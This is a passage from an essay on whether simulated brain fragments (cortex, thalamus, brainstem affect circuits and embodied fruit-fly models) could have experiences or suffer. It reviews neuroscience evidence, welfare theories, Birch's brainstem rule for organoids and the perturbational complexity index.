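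Recent work includes models with and without a thalamus. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* (2025) describes work on the enlarged Blue Brain column, which still uses virtual fibres in place of a thalamus. In *Biophysical modeling of thalamocortical circuit dynamics* (2026), Zikopoulos, Matuk and colleagues model loops through both core and matrix cells to study synchrony and sleep spindles. *The Impact of Cortical Lesions on Thalamo-Cortical Network Dynamics* (2016) used an older model to study stroke. That model has a relay nucleus, a reticular nucleus and a nucleus resembling the intralaminar ones, all connected to a simple cortex.

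A rule that calls for ethics review whenever a model includes both cortex and thalamus would cover some very small systems. *Engineering a thalamo-cortico-thalamic circuit on SpiNNaker* (2014) describes a loop of 1,090 neurons. With normal settings, its activity resembled the EEG of quiet wakefulness. When the researchers disconnected the reticular nucleus, the activity changed to something like deep sleep. Few people would think this circuit woke up or fell asleep in any sense that matters to its welfare. The same rule would exempt the simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, which is a stronger candidate for experience under three of the four theories. Reviewers would do better to ask whether distant cortical areas exchange signals, whether activity ignites across them, and whether feedback to the dendrites can make the cells fire.

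## Do brainstem arousal and affect systems bring the capacity to suffer?

The central thalamus gets signals from the brainstem, so a modeller who has joined cortex to thalamus may well add the brainstem next. The brainstem contains two kinds of circuit that matter for welfare. Arousal circuits keep the cortex awake, though in a simulation a background current can probably replace much of their effect. Affect circuits take part in pain, fear, hunger and other states that feel good or bad, and some neuroscientists think they can produce feelings without any cortex. If so, a small piece of simulated midbrain (the top of the brainstem) could suffer even if a much larger piece of simulated cortex could not.

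### The arousal nuclei

In 1949 Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun stimulated the brainstems of lightly anaesthetised cats. Across the whole cortex, the slow waves in the cats' EEG gave way to the fast, small waves of a waking animal. Damage in the same region could make animals drowsy or comatose. Merker recounts in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) that these findings shocked researchers who had assumed that the cortex controls its own sleeping and waking.

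Moruzzi and Magoun described a single activating system in the reticular formation, a loose mesh of neurons in the brainstem's core. Anatomists now describe a network of separate nuclei, several of them outside that core. The *Harvard Ascending Arousal Network Atlas* (2023) maps ten of these nuclei in the human brainstem.

| Nucleus | Main transmitter | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| Locus coeruleus | Noradrenaline | Responds to surprise and threat |
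| Dorsal raphe, median raphe | Serotonin | Influence mood |
| Ventral tegmental area | Dopamine | Reward and motivation |
| Pedunculotegmental and laterodorsal tegmental nuclei | Acetylcholine | Dreaming sleep, movement |
| Midbrain reticular formation, pontis oralis | Mostly glutamate | Posture and orienting |
| Parabrachial complex | Mostly glutamate | Passes on signals of injury and illness |
| Periaqueductal grey | Several | Defence, cries, control of pain |

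Signals from these nuclei reach the cortex by two main routes, one through the thalamus and the other through the hypothalamus and the basal forebrain, a region on the underside of the brain. In 2011 Patrick Fuller and colleagues compared the routes in rats. Extensive damage to the thalamus had little effect on wakefulness, as judged by EEG and behaviour. Large lesions of the basal forebrain, or lesions of the parabrachial nucleus and a neighbouring area, left rats unresponsive, with an EEG slower than one wave per second. Rats can evidently stay awake with very little thalamus, but the experiment doesn't show what they experience.

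In 2024, Brian Edlow, Hannah Kinney and colleagues published a map of the human brain network that sustains wakefulness. They scanned the brains of three people who had died without neurological disease, traced the fibre bundles, and stained sections to identify the cells. According to the abstract in the MGH Center for Neurotechnology and Neurorecovery's *Neural network that sustains wakefulness in humans* (2024), they found pathways linking the arousal nuclei to one another and to the default-mode network. They also analysed fMRI scans of 84 living volunteers, in which the ventral tegmental area was a widely connected hub. *Researchers Map Neural Connections Key to Wakefulness in the Human Brain* (Bertagnolli, 2024) reports that the group had begun a trial of stimulating this hub in people left comatose by a head injury.

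Damage to these pathways often accompanies coma. *Multimodal MRI reveals three-tiered pathological co-alterations in prolonged disorders of consciousness* cites a study in which comatose patients had about 20% fewer connections from the upper brainstem to the thalamus, hypothalamus and basal forebrain. But people in a vegetative state still have sleep-wake cycles, and the review *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* concludes that activating the arousal system isn't enough for consciousness. This fits the view that the system plays an enabling role, at least for the nuclei that mainly adjust how excitable the cortex is.

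### Circuits for pain and emotion

Two regions in the atlas, the parabrachial complex and the periaqueductal grey, are also part of the brain's pain circuitry, so a faithful emulation of the arousal network would include part of that circuitry.

The parabrachial nucleus receives signals about tissue damage from the spinal cord and sends them on to the amygdala, hypothalamus and thalamus. In 2015 Richard Palmiter's group studied one type of parabrachial neuron in mice. When the researchers silenced these neurons, the mice reacted less to painful shocks and formed weaker memories of them. Activating the neurons made mice freeze and could create a fear memory without any shock.

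The periaqueductal grey, a region in the midbrain, helps to organise fighting, fleeing and freezing, and can also suppress pain. In 1969 David Reynolds performed abdominal surgery on three rats, stimulating this region instead of using a chemical anaesthetic. Stimulating it in conscious people can cause powerful emotional reactions, according to Merker. A simulated periaqueductal grey might therefore ease or worsen a larger model's pain, depending on which neurons were active.

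The hypothalamus monitors needs such as food, water and warmth. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson used light to activate hunger neurons in mice, and activating only 800 of them set off voracious eating within minutes. Sternson's group later showed that mice avoid flavours and places associated with activity in these neurons. The simplest explanation is that the activity feels unpleasant, as hunger does, although avoidance learning alone doesn't prove it.

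### The case for feeling below the cortex

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper removed large pieces of cortex from epileptic patients under local anaesthetic, talking to them throughout. In 1954 they summarised 750 such operations and reported that removing cortex had never interrupted a patient's consciousness. Absence seizures, by contrast, can involve almost nothing except a lapse of consciousness, and they begin in both hemispheres at once. Stimulating the cortex sometimes triggered other seizures, but never the full electrical pattern of an absence seizure. Penfield and Jasper proposed that a system in the upper brainstem completes the processing needed for consciousness, but only together with the cortex.

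Their patients kept most of their cortex, so the operations show only that no single removed piece was indispensable. Merker goes further, arguing that the upper brainstem alone can support a basic form of consciousness.

Merker's argument starts from the problem of deciding what to do next. An animal has to combine information about where things are, which actions are available and what it needs. Merker thinks this happens in the roof of the midbrain, where the superior colliculus maps the surroundings and directs the gaze. The superior colliculus receives signals about possible actions from the basal ganglia, and it connects to the periaqueductal grey and hypothalamus, which represent needs. On his account, experience is the simplified model of a body in a world that lets the brain compare all three kinds of information quickly.

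Merker's best example is breathing, which goes unnoticed while blood gases stay within normal limits. When they don't, the animal may have to clear its airway or escape, and it feels suffocation. This explains well why feelings would be useful, but not why weighing a need against the circumstances has to feel like anything, since a robot could also weigh its battery level against the distance to a charger.

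Experiments on animals give the theory some support. Rats still climb, groom, play, swim, mate and defend themselves after researchers remove their cortex. Females can raise pups, though less competently than normal. A casual observer wouldn't notice anything wrong with these rats, as with the mice that grew almost no cortex. Cats that lost their cortex in infancy can learn to choose the correct arm of a maze by sight.

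The human evidence comes mainly from children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of a fetus's cerebral hemispheres are destroyed, for example by a stroke, and fluid fills the space. In 2003, Merker joined an internet group for parents and carers and read more than 26,000 of its messages. He also spent a week with five families, filming children aged from 10 months to 5 years. The children smiled, laughed, fussed and cried in response to events, and they preferred particular people, toys and tunes. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on toys. They also had absence seizures, and their parents could tell when these were happening.

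In 1999 Alan Shewmon and colleagues assessed four children with hydranencephaly and judged all four conscious by ordinary neurological standards. The sample is tiny, and families who join a support group are likely to have the children who survive and respond best. Still, a few clear cases would refute the claim that such children are always unresponsive.

Jaak Panksepp reached a similar view by stimulating deep parts of animals' brains. He described seven basic emotional systems in mammals, including fear, rage, care and play. Animals work to turn on stimulation at some sites and to escape it at others, which he took as evidence that the stimulation feels good or bad. Antonio Damasio holds that feelings begin with brainstem maps of the body's condition, especially in the parabrachial nucleus and a nucleus below it, and that the cortex elaborates them. Mark Solms argues in *The Hidden Spring*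 (2021) that feeling is the basis of all consciousness and that the periaqueductal grey ranks the body's competing needs.

Deep stimulation can also produce intense emotion in people. In 1999 Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues reported on a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease who had no history of depression. Seconds after they turned on an electrode in her substantia nigra, a midbrain nucleus, she began to cry and said she no longer wanted to live. Her despair lifted less than 90 seconds after they turned the electrode off. A current in a very small part of the midbrain can therefore trigger terrible suffering. But her cortex was intact and its activity changed too, so the case doesn't show that the midbrain could produce suffering on its own.

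### Replies from the cortical side

Children with hydranencephaly usually have some cortex left, often at the back of the brain and along the midline, and critics can argue that this cortex produces their responses. Merker replies that these children usually hear well although their auditory cortex rarely survives, and often see poorly although some visual cortex commonly does. The remaining cortex is therefore unlikely to explain their reactions to sound. This is weaker evidence about their emotions, which surviving midline cortex might influence.

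He also cites a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper studied in the 1920s. She had no neural tissue above the thalamus, and her thalamus didn't work, yet she had a recognisably human smile. Her case shows that people can smile without a cortex, but it leaves open whether someone can smile without feeling anything.

Many critics therefore accept the behaviour but deny that it demonstrates experience. In a commentary published with Merker's article, Ralf-Peter Behrendt argues that purposeful behaviour may not depend on consciousness, so the brainstem could control action while the cortex remained the organ of consciousness. Physiologists had made a similar assumption when they called the hissing and clawing of cats without a cortex "sham rage". In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren cut rats' brains at the midbrain, and the rats still licked at sweet solutions and gaped at bitter ones. If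 facial expressions proved feeling, animals could feel with even less brain than Merker proposes.

The children's behaviour is much richer than a reflex grimace. They seem to expect familiar events, and they can build up a game with an adult from smiles to laughter. But all of this could occur without experience, and researchers don't agree on any behaviour that would require it.

Other critics accept that the midbrain matters but say that it supports something other than experience. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, agrees that it is crucial for consciousness in the sense of being awake, but distinguishes this from phenomenal consciousness, or experience in the sense used here. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini drew a comparable distinction and later published, in *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex*, a letter from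 a grandmother who had raised a child with hydranencephaly to the age of 4 and thought that he had "ignored reality". Carers' observations deserve weight because they know these children far better than any theorist does, but carers and sceptics see the same smiles and the dispute is over whether those smiles reflect experience.

Adults who suffer massive damage to the cortex on both sides typically enter a vegetative state, which looks like direct evidence that the brainstem isn't enough for experience. Merker answers that such damage also disrupts brainstem circuits that had come to rely on input from the cortex. Shewmon's group suggested that when a child loses the cortex before birth, the brainstem might develop to take over some of the cortex's functions. Merker thinks this explanation is unnecessary, but if it is right, such children are poor evidence about a simulated brainstem copied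 from an ordinary adult, which would not have developed that way.

The cortex also seems to contribute to the unpleasantness of pain, since some patients no longer mind their pain after surgery on the cingulate cortex. But in 2016 Justin Feinstein and colleagues described a man with extensive damage to the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala on both sides of his brain. Judging by his reports, face, voice and movements, he felt pain normally and sometimes excessively. K. J. S. Anand, another commentator on Merker's article, adds that destroying or stimulating the thalamus alters pain in adults, but doing the same to the touch areas of the cortex doesn't.

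These findings make it more likely that the insula and cingulate regulate the unpleasantness of pain than that they are its only source. They don't establish Merker's view, because Feinstein's patient had plenty of other cortex. The evidence shows that emotional behaviour can be well organised without much cortex, but it doesn't show whether any feeling accompanies that behaviour. This makes suffering in a midbrain a serious possibility, even if the cortical view is more likely.

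### Experience without suffering

Even if the cortex were enough for experience, affect circuits would still matter to suffering, because a being can have an experience that it doesn't mind. The clearest human example is pain asymbolia. People with this condition can tell that a pinprick is painful, but they don't pull away and sometimes smile or laugh. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six such patients, all with damage to the insula.

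Feinstein's patient had lost his insula on both sides and still minded pain, so insula damage can't be the whole explanation of asymbolia. Philosophers also disagree about what asymbolia is. Nikola Grahek took it to show that pain has a sensory part and an unpleasant part, which brain damage can separate. Colin Klein thinks the patients have stopped caring about their bodies, since they also ignore threats that involve no pain. On both accounts, registering an injury is different from being bothered by it.

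Even if a simulated block of touch cortex does have experiences, a pattern of activity that accompanies a burn in a whole rat might come with a sensation but no distress in the isolated block.

In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers imagines a more extreme case: beings he calls Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. They see, think and pursue goals, but never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion. Chalmers argues that killing one merely to save time would be plainly wrong, and concludes that consciousness matters morally even without the capacity to suffer.

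Whether anything can go badly for a Vulcan depends on what welfare is. If welfare consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain, as hedonism holds, nothing can go badly for a Vulcan. If welfare consists in getting what you want, frustrating a Vulcan's goals harms it, provided that a goal without feeling counts as a desire. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and achievement, are good for you whether or not you enjoy them, which implies that deceiving a Vulcan or ending its projects harms it.

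None of this gives much reason to worry about a column. It has no projects, knowledge or desires, so non-hedonist views mostly imply, as hedonism does, that it can't be harmed without valence. The views would differ on an accurate emulation of a person's whole cortex, which might have beliefs and plans. If it did, leaving out its affect circuits would remove one kind of harm but leave others.

### The brainstem rule for organoids

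Birch proposes that researchers should treat a neural organoid as a sentience candidate if it develops or connects to a functioning brainstem that regulates arousal and leads to sleep-wake cycles. A sentience candidate is a system whose sentience is a realistic enough possibility that policy shouldn't ignore it. He adds that a moratorium or an indefinite ban on making that type of organoid may then be appropriate.

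Birch points out that nearly everyone agrees a brain-dead person isn't sentient, and that today's organoids also lack a functioning brainstem. He wants researchers with very different theories to support the rule. Those who agree with Merker have a reason to because they think the brainstem itself could feel, and those who favour the cortex can see the brainstem as what would wake up the cortical tissue attached to it.

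Browning and Veit (2023) describe a broader principle, which one of them had defended with Birch in 2021. It would regulate organoids according to whether they have the neural architecture that any credible theory considers sufficient for experience. This would cover more cases than Birch's rule, but it would be much harder to apply because a laboratory would first have to settle which theories are credible and what each requires.

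However, we can learn little about living, active cortex without a brainstem from the agreement about brain death, because a brain-dead person has lost the function of both cortex and brainstem. Researchers might also produce sleep-wake cycles without a brainstem. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project on organoids that contain forebrain regions relevant to arousal, which will test whether learning depends on sleep-wake cycles. An organoid that had such cycles but no brainstem would fall outside the wording of Birch's rule, yet it would have much of what the cortical side worries about.

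### A number in place of a nucleus

Birch wrote the rule for living tissue, and it works much less well for software. A modeller can make a simulated column switch between waking-like and sleep-like activity by raising a single parameter, the background drive, for sixteen simulated hours and lowering it for eight. The column then has a sleep-wake cycle without any simulated arousal nuclei.

The rule doesn't apply to this column if "functioning brainstem" refers to anatomy, no matter how long the column stays in a waking-like state. If the phrase covers anything that regulates arousal, the rule applies to the column, but also to trivial programs that nobody considers candidates for sentience. One example is the model of the human sleep-wake cycle that Andrew Phillips and Peter Robinson published in 2007. It reproduces the daily timing of sleep and waking with a few equations for the average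 activity of groups of brainstem and hypothalamic neurons.

The rule is sensible for organoids because the parts of living tissue tend to develop together. A brainstem mature enough to regulate arousal would probably also contain a periaqueductal grey, a parabrachial nucleus and millions of working connections. In software, a modeller can include any one of these without the rest, so a sleep-wake cycle is no longer evidence that the others are present.

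Constant input also doesn't do everything that the arousal nuclei do. Munn, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *The ascending arousal system shapes neural dynamics to mediate awareness*, used fMRI to study brief bursts of activity in the locus coeruleus and basal forebrain. Changes in activity across the cortex were closely timed to these bursts. In experienced meditators, changes linked to the locus coeruleus accompanied internal shifts in awareness. The locus coeruleus is hard to image because it is only a few millimetres across, so the result needs support from direct recordings. If it holds up, constant input leaves out the effects of these bursts, but a modeller could add them by replaying a recording, without simulating a nucleus.

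The background drive doesn't depend on whether anything good or bad is happening, which is the main reason to separate arousal from affect when assessing whether a simulation could suffer.

A reviewer could therefore ask whether a simulated nucleus or a numerical parameter keeps the simulated cortex in a waking-like state, and whether the model includes working affect circuits. Working affect circuits should prompt a review even if the model has no cortex. Birch's rule wouldn't cover CerebroSim's generic brainstem, which apparently has no specific pain or arousal circuits.

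### Why small parts could come first

A laboratory that builds small circuits before large ones could reach affect circuits early, because some of them are small. The hunger experiment needed 800 neurons, and a rat's locus coeruleus has roughly 1,500 on each side, while the original Blue Brain column had about 31,000. Researchers have already mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex at the level of synapses, and the parabrachial nucleus on one side of a mouse's brain is smaller than that.

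On Merker's theory, the small size of brainstem systems doesn't show that they lack experience. He ties consciousness to particular connections between particular systems, not to a threshold of brain size or complexity. He thinks a jellyfish's nerve net lacks experience because it lacks that arrangement, not because it is simple.

The same theory makes single nuclei look fairly safe. The 800 hunger neurons affected a mouse with a whole brain, and in isolation they might have nothing to act on. An isolated periaqueductal grey has no map of the world or choice of actions to combine with its signals of need. For Merker, the risky step would be connecting it to a superior colliculus and the output of the basal ganglia, so that all three influence one another. Solms would probably worry earlier, as soon as a model had several needs of its own and had to rank them.

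This also affects the alternative of starting with small whole brains. A larval zebrafish has only about 100,000 neurons, but they include a hypothalamus and a counterpart of the superior colliculus. Merker places the origin of his system at the beginning of vertebrate evolution. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend emulating a complete zebrafish before any mammal. That emulation would therefore contain much of what Merker thinks consciousness needs, without any mammalian cortex.

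The two views of where feeling occurs disagree about which fragment is dangerous:

| Fragment | If experience needs a cortex | If the midbrain is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex without affect circuits | Possible experience, perhaps with little or no valence | No experience |
| Midbrain with affect circuits, no cortex | No experience | Possible suffering |

Someone who is unsure which view is right and cares most about preventing suffering should prefer to build the cortex first and add the affect circuits late. This preference is weaker if the model includes the insula and cingulate cortex, because these might produce unpleasantness on their own. Connecting a waking-like cortex to working affect circuits risks suffering on both views.

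A laboratory that studies pain or depression needs the affect circuits from the start. It could simulate the periaqueductal grey and the colliculus separately and feed each one recorded signals from the other, so that the two never interact. Under Merker's theory, that would lower the risk of suffering, but the laboratory couldn't see how the circuits affect each other, which may be what it set out to study.

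## Does a fragment need a body or a world to have experiences?

A simulated cortex joined to a thalamus and a brainstem would still have no eyes, limbs or stomach. Many people think this alone would rule out experience, but they could mean any of three claims:

1. Experience requires present interaction with a body or a world.
2. Experience requires a history of such interaction, even if the interaction has stopped.
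3. Experience requires a living body that maintains itself.

These claims can lead to different conclusions about the same tissue. A surgically disconnected hemisphere has almost no interaction with the world now, but it is alive and interacted with the world before the surgery.

### People cut off from the world

Illness, drugs and sleep can all interrupt a person's interaction with the world. In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brainstem cuts nearly all the motor pathways, usually sparing only blinking and vertical eye movements, which patients can use to communicate. They are plainly conscious. Bayne and colleagues note that some patients lose even these movements, and there is every reason to think they remain conscious. But they can still see and hear, so they have lost only the ability to act on the world.

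Dreaming and ketamine both reduce the brain's input and output. At some doses, ketamine blocks signals from the world and from inside the body well enough for surgery, yet some people have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences under it. In both cases the nerves are intact, and the disconnection is a temporary change in how the brain handles signals.

Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, comes closer to physical disconnection. In the worst cases, patients are completely paralysed, including the face and eyes, and lose much of their sensation, but not all of it. The condition can look like brain death, although brain scans are normal and the EEG shows waking or slightly slowed activity. Some patients who recovered remembered being vividly conscious while completely paralysed. Bayne and colleagues also cite a conscious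 patient who had lost sight, hearing, touch and all movement at once.

A defender of the first claim can reply that no case combines total, permanent disconnection with a report of experience, since a report requires some reconnection. Memories of Guillain-Barré syndrome might also come from its less severe stages. But if experience consisted partly of present interaction, it should fade as interaction declines, whereas ketamine and Guillain-Barré syndrome can produce intense hallucinations. This makes the first claim unlikely but doesn't refute it.

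These cases are not evidence against the other two claims. All these people had interacted with the world for years before they lost contact with it, and they had living bodies throughout. Their blood still carried sugar, oxygen and hormones to the brain, and some neurons in the hypothalamus respond directly to the blood's chemistry, so the brain was never completely cut off from the body.

The terror under ketamine also shows that an experience can be very unpleasant without an unpleasant stimulus at the time. Leaving out pain receptors is therefore weak protection against such experiences in an emulation that includes working affect circuits.

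### Does a past count if someone copied it?

Organoids have never interacted with a world, which raises the question of whether experience requires a history of such interaction. History might matter because it shapes the brain's wiring. If so, an emulation made from an accurate scan of an adult brain would copy that wiring and would not need a history of its own.

Alternatively, history might matter in itself. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact physical replica of him. He argued that the replica's words and thoughts would have no meaning, because it had never encountered the things they were supposedly about. The need for a history is more plausible for meaning than for feeling, since it's hard to believe that the replica could stub its toe and feel nothing merely because it was new.

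If history matters only through the wiring it leaves behind, fragments differ in how much history they preserve. A model built from the reconstructed cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex would preserve traces of one mouse's life. The composite Blue Brain column would preserve much less, and CerebroSim's random local connections would preserve almost nothing.

### Externalism

Externalists hold that the physical basis of experience extends beyond the brain into the body and the environment. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë published a version in 2001 in which seeing depends on practical knowledge of how sensations change with movement. On their account, a tomato looks round partly because you know how the view would change if you walked around it.

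Dreams are the obvious objection to the externalist view that experience depends on interaction with the world. Noë later answered that dreams are unstable and poor in detail because there is no real scene to stabilize them. That may explain how dreaming differs from waking perception, but dreams are still experiences. If the externalist adds that dreamers rely on skills they learned while awake, the view requires only that the dreamer interacted with the world in the past.

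Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli have a better argument, based on what it would take to keep a brain working normally in a vat. They argued that the equipment would have to feed the brain, respond to its signals and regulate its chemistry, and would therefore amount to a substitute body. On this view, the random input to a simulated column is a poor substitute for a body, because it doesn't respond to anything the column does. Replayed recordings from a thalamus have the same limitation.

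An externalist should worry more about a fragment once it has a simulated body, if a virtual world counts as an environment. Internalists, who include most theorists of consciousness, treat the body and world only as causes of experience. For them, a body matters if it changes the activity inside the fragment, and a modeller could produce the same change by other means.

### Biological naturalism

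Anil Seth, one of Bayne's co-authors, argues that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) allows that life need not be based on carbon. His view is compatible with islands of awareness, since a brain kept alive outside its body is still living tissue.

Part of Seth's case is that a digital computer follows rules for manipulating symbols and can only approximate many continuous processes. He suggests that the brain may depend on functions that are not computations in this sense, such as electrical fields, precise timing and freely diffusing transmitters. Metabolism, the chemistry by which cells obtain energy and rebuild themselves, is another example, because it necessarily involves particular materials.

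The other part concerns staying alive. In his 2021 book *Being You*, Seth argues that the brain continually predicts and controls the body's internal condition, such as heartbeat and temperature, and that emotions are experiences of this control. The processes that keep a body alive extend down to single cells, which constantly replace their own parts. A computer has nothing similar, because it doesn't have to maintain itself to run a program.

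Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. For example, an analogue chip has continuous voltages and precise timing. If one of these properties is what matters, a machine could be conscious without being alive.

Another reply is that simulating something is sometimes the same as doing it. A simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet, but a commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add. This helps the functionalist only if experience is more like adding than like raining, which is what the two sides disagree about.

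A modeller could also simulate metabolism. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, a summary of Seth's position, observes that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete brain simulation would have to include it. A program could track each cell's energy and stop the cell from firing when its energy ran out. Seth's supporters can answer that this keeps nothing alive, since the computer runs equally well whether the simulated energy is high or zero. But they then have to explain why feeling requires real self-maintenance instead of the same pattern of causes and effects. Until someone does, biological naturalism gives reasonable grounds to doubt that a simulation could suffer, but not enough to rule it out.

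The table sets out what each claim implies. The first two rows assume that some simulation could have experiences.

| Experience requires | Simulated column alone | Simulated column with a virtual body | Disconnected living hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present interaction | No experience | Possible, if virtual interaction counts | No experience, unless the few surviving connections are enough |
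| A history of interaction | Possible only if its wiring preserves an animal's history | Possible, also through long learning in the virtual world | Possible |
| A living body | No experience | No experience, unless the system is itself alive in the relevant sense | Possible, since the tissue is alive |

### What a simulated body adds

*The embodied brain* (2026), a review of embodied models, distinguishes two feedback loops that a body closes. One runs within the body, where a motor signal moves a leg and sensors in the leg report its new position. The other runs through the outside world, where the movement changes what the animal sees, smells and touches. A column that receives replayed recordings has neither loop, because its input would be the same whatever it did.

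When a system has a body and a world, its actions have consequences, such as reaching food or hitting a wall, but these don't have to be good or bad for the system. A simulated fly that walks into a wall might only receive different numbers from its sensors.

Valence becomes a more serious possibility when the body has internal variables that the system must keep within limits, such as energy and water. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin showed how such needs can define reward. In a simple version of their model, $h_i$ is the present level of a variable and $h_i^*$ is its ideal level. The animal's overall need is

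$$D = \sqrt{\sum_i (h_i^* - h_i)^2},$$

and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces $D$. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of energy and 4 short of water, so $D$ is 5. A drink that restores the water reduces $D$ to 3, for a reward of 2. A second drink of the same size raises $D$ back to 5 and has a reward of −2. The same event is thus good or bad depending on the animal's condition, much as drinking is pleasant only when you're thirsty.

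Yet a short program can compute this formula, and few people would think the program felt thirst. A thermostat also keeps a variable within limits. Internal needs and reward signals are relevant to valence because they resemble what affect circuits process in animals, but they don't settle whether anything is felt. They also don't require a virtual body, because a modeller can connect a variable called "energy" directly to a simulated hypothalamus.

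### Fruit flies in virtual bodies

The most advanced embodied brain models are of fruit flies. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain into a network of about 140,000 point neurons, without a body. *NeuroMechFly v2*, published the same year, simulated a fly body with vision and smell. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (2025), Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues added a body that can both walk and fly. They controlled it with artificial networks trained to imitate real flies, using about 64 minutes of recorded walking and none of the fly's wiring. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller that has the layout of the fly's wiring diagram but learns to move the body through training.

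In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, as The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports. Its video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Two of them steer and another sets the walking speed, through conversions the team chose by hand. Controllers that others had already trained to imitate flies then move the legs. The brain model therefore influences when the fly turns or grooms, but it doesn't compute the leg movements. The company calls the model's visual input somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects behaviour.

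Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how misleading realistic movement can be. They connected a fly body to the wiring diagram of a roundworm, which has no legs. They sent signals from the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a network to convert the worm's motor activity into leg movements. The result walked much like a fly. They think a random network could have replaced the worm's, since all the learning took place in the network that produced the leg movements.

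Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran a network of 172,433 neurons from the fly's brain and nerve cord in the NeuroMechFly body, without trained parts. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources, compared with 18% after they shuffled the network's connections. When they replayed the fly's own leg commands from a different starting angle with its senses off, it reached only 2%, which shows that sensory feedback mattered to the behaviour.

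But a hand-written rule computed the turns. It multiplied the difference in odour between the left and right by one number from the network, which the researchers call "valence". They use the word for the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance, without implying feeling. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show that the wiring computes the turn.

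Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the system to measure how much the rule contributed. The rebuilt system reached 22.8 of the 32 sources with the rule and 1.9 without it, no better than a random walk. When he kept the rule and fixed the valence number at +1, the intact network reached 23.5 sources, a shuffled one reached 22.9, and one without its main odour-learning circuit reached 24.8. So in this rebuild, the network contributed little to navigation beyond a decision to approach.

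Muñoz Arias's own models, based on one female and one male fly, show what the wiring can do with less help. Sugar made the simulated fly extend its mouthparts, and its legs resisted a push. The resistance survived 39 of 40 changes to the simulated muscles and motors, so it seems to depend more on the wiring than on the body. But neither model could stand or coordinate six legs. He used a ready-made controller for walking, which took commands from three types of neuron, and needed a trained controller for stable flight.

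These results are a reason not to infer feelings from an embodied model's behaviour. Minnick and colleagues also trained their fly to avoid an odour by weakening certain synapses while the fly smelled it. The valence number fell from 1.41 to −0.33, and none of 20 flies then reached the source. The researchers imposed the "punishment" and their rule produced the turn, though a viewer could easily take this for dislike. In the unadjusted network, the same punishment without the odour had almost the same effect. As with DishBrain, the change in behaviour doesn't require the system to prefer anything.

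The bodies also lack most of what would make an event good or bad for a fly. Eon Systems lists hunger, arousal and learning among the influences largely missing from its model. *Distributed control circuits across a brain and cord connectome* reports that the neurons controlling a real fly's hormones and internal organs respond mostly to sensors in the same part of the body. A virtual body made of joints and surfaces has no hormones or organs for those neurons to regulate.

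Minnick and colleagues suggest replacing their imposed signal with one from the network's own dopamine neurons. That change, combined with a virtual gut and a changing level of hunger, would matter more for valence than better legs or eyes. Such work could also take place outside laboratories with ethics committees. Pinheiro (2026) reports in *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* that hobbyists have already put versions of the fly's wiring into video games, in one case as a compressed file of about 23 megabytes.

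## Can complexity measures detect experience in a simulated fragment?

Behaviour is a poor guide to what a simulated fly feels, and a simulated column doesn't behave at all. Doctors have a similar problem with brain-injured patients who can't move or speak. One of their best tools is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which scores how complex the brain's response to a pulse of stimulation is. The test requires no movement, speech or working senses, and a modeller can compute a version for a simulation. PCI separates conscious from unconscious states very well in people, but a high score in a simulation mainly shows that the model's activity resembles that of waking tissue.

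### How the index works

Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, start from the idea that every experience is a single whole and also differs from countless other possible experiences. A brain that supports experience should therefore respond to a local disturbance with activity that spreads widely and takes different forms in different places. They measure this in five steps:

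1. A magnetic coil held against the head gives a patch of cortex a brief pulse, usually 150 times or more, while electrodes on the scalp record the EEG.
2. The researchers average the responses, which cancels most of the activity that the pulse didn't cause.
3. A program uses the average to estimate the electrical current at thousands of places in the cortex during the first 300 milliseconds.
4. The program compares these currents with activity before the pulse. It writes 1 wherever a place is significantly active at a given moment and 0 everywhere else, which produces a grid of places against times.
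5. A compression algorithm counts the distinct patterns in the grid, and the program scales the count by what a random grid with the same share of ones would give.

A score can be low because the activity stays local and leaves the grid nearly empty, or because many places respond in the same way and make the grid repetitive. Casali and colleagues show both in one volunteer, who scored 0.51 while awake. In deep sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response and a score of 0.21. A stronger pulse set off a slow wave across much of the cortex, but the score reached only 0.23.

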